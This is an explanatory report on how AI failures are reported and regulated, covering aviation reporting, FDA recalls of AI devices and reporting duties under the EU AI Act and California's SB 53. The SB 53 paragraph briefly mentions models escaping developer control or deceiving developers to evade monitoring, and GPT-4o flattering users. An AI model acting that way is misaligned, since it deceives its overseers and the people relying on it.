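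Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation about mistakes and near misses. It removes names before adding the reports to a public database, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. These protections encourage people to describe mistakes that nobody else saw. But the reports are voluntary, so NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs.

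*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning from reports without knowing the failure rate. The method tests whether any group of people appears among the reports more often than expected from its share of users. It updates the test as each report arrives and corrects for the number of groups compared.

Suppose people over 65 are 10% of a health chatbot's users but file 25% of the reports, 2.5 times their share of users. They may experience more failures, or they may just be more willing to complain. If harmed people over 65 are at most 1.5 times as likely to file a report as harmed users in general, the group's rate of harm must still be at least 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, times the average. This conclusion depends on the limit of 1.5, which needs support from a survey or other evidence.

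Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. Both times it found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. This shows that the method can work with good data. An AI company would have to disclose who uses its product; otherwise the expected shares would be guesses. A group that rarely reports anything could suffer a great deal without triggering the alarm.

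### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have a longer history of compulsory reporting than chatbots. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was an error in a diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

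About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices with no reported clinical validation. Such devices exist partly because the usual route to market, a procedure called 510(k), often requires no new trial with patients. The maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require clinical testing or closer monitoring after release.

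The early recalls are good evidence that pre-release tests missed faults, but weaker evidence that clinical testing would have caught them, because clinically tested and untested devices may differ in other ways. A small trial could also have missed the rarer faults. A recall requires someone to find the fault, so a device with no recalls may be reliable, little used or poorly monitored.

Recall figures are hard to compare between types of company without knowing how many patients their devices scanned. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, roughly eight times as many per device as other makers. Pressure from investors may have led them to release devices too quickly. But if, on average, each of their devices also scanned eight times as many patients, the number of recalls per patient would be about the same.

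### Duties in force in December 2026

Laws can require companies to collect and report information they would prefer to keep private. The main rules in the European Union and the United States differ in whom they cover and how serious a failure has to be before it must be reported.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most powerful models | Test models, including with attacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
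| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring or medicine | Monitor performance throughout the system's life; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
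| US medical device rules | Device makers | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | In force |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The postponed rules are the Act's most detailed on monitoring, and will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Separate EU rules already require makers of medical devices to report serious incidents.

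A provider's deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when it becomes aware of it. The term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider that monitors poorly becomes aware of fewer incidents and so has less to report. A slow fall in accuracy that causes no identifiable injury may not count as a serious incident, although it could affect far more people than one dramatic failure. Regulators will have to inspect how providers monitor their systems to tell whether those with few reports are safe or inattentive.

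SB 53 sets a higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and causing death or injury, theft of model weights that leads to such harm, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. GPT-4o's flattery of millions of users for a few days in 2025 would probably not qualify. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, whose public reports, due from 2027, will combine incidents and omit names. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

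The FDA's rules cover smaller harms but depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. If software misses a tumour, the doctor may find the tumour a year later and never suspect the software. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the FDA cautions that its database of these reports cannot show how often such deaths and injuries occur. Some programs that advise clinicians are not legally devices, so the reporting rules do not cover them. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift, which suggests it did not consider the existing reports sufficient.

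None of these laws gives the public a general count of how often people use each system, so outsiders usually cannot calculate incident rates from published reports.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The US administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. An audit of internal controls can show whether a company follows its procedures. To measure and report how often its models fail, the auditors would also need samples of real use, a definition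 of failure and permission to publish the result.
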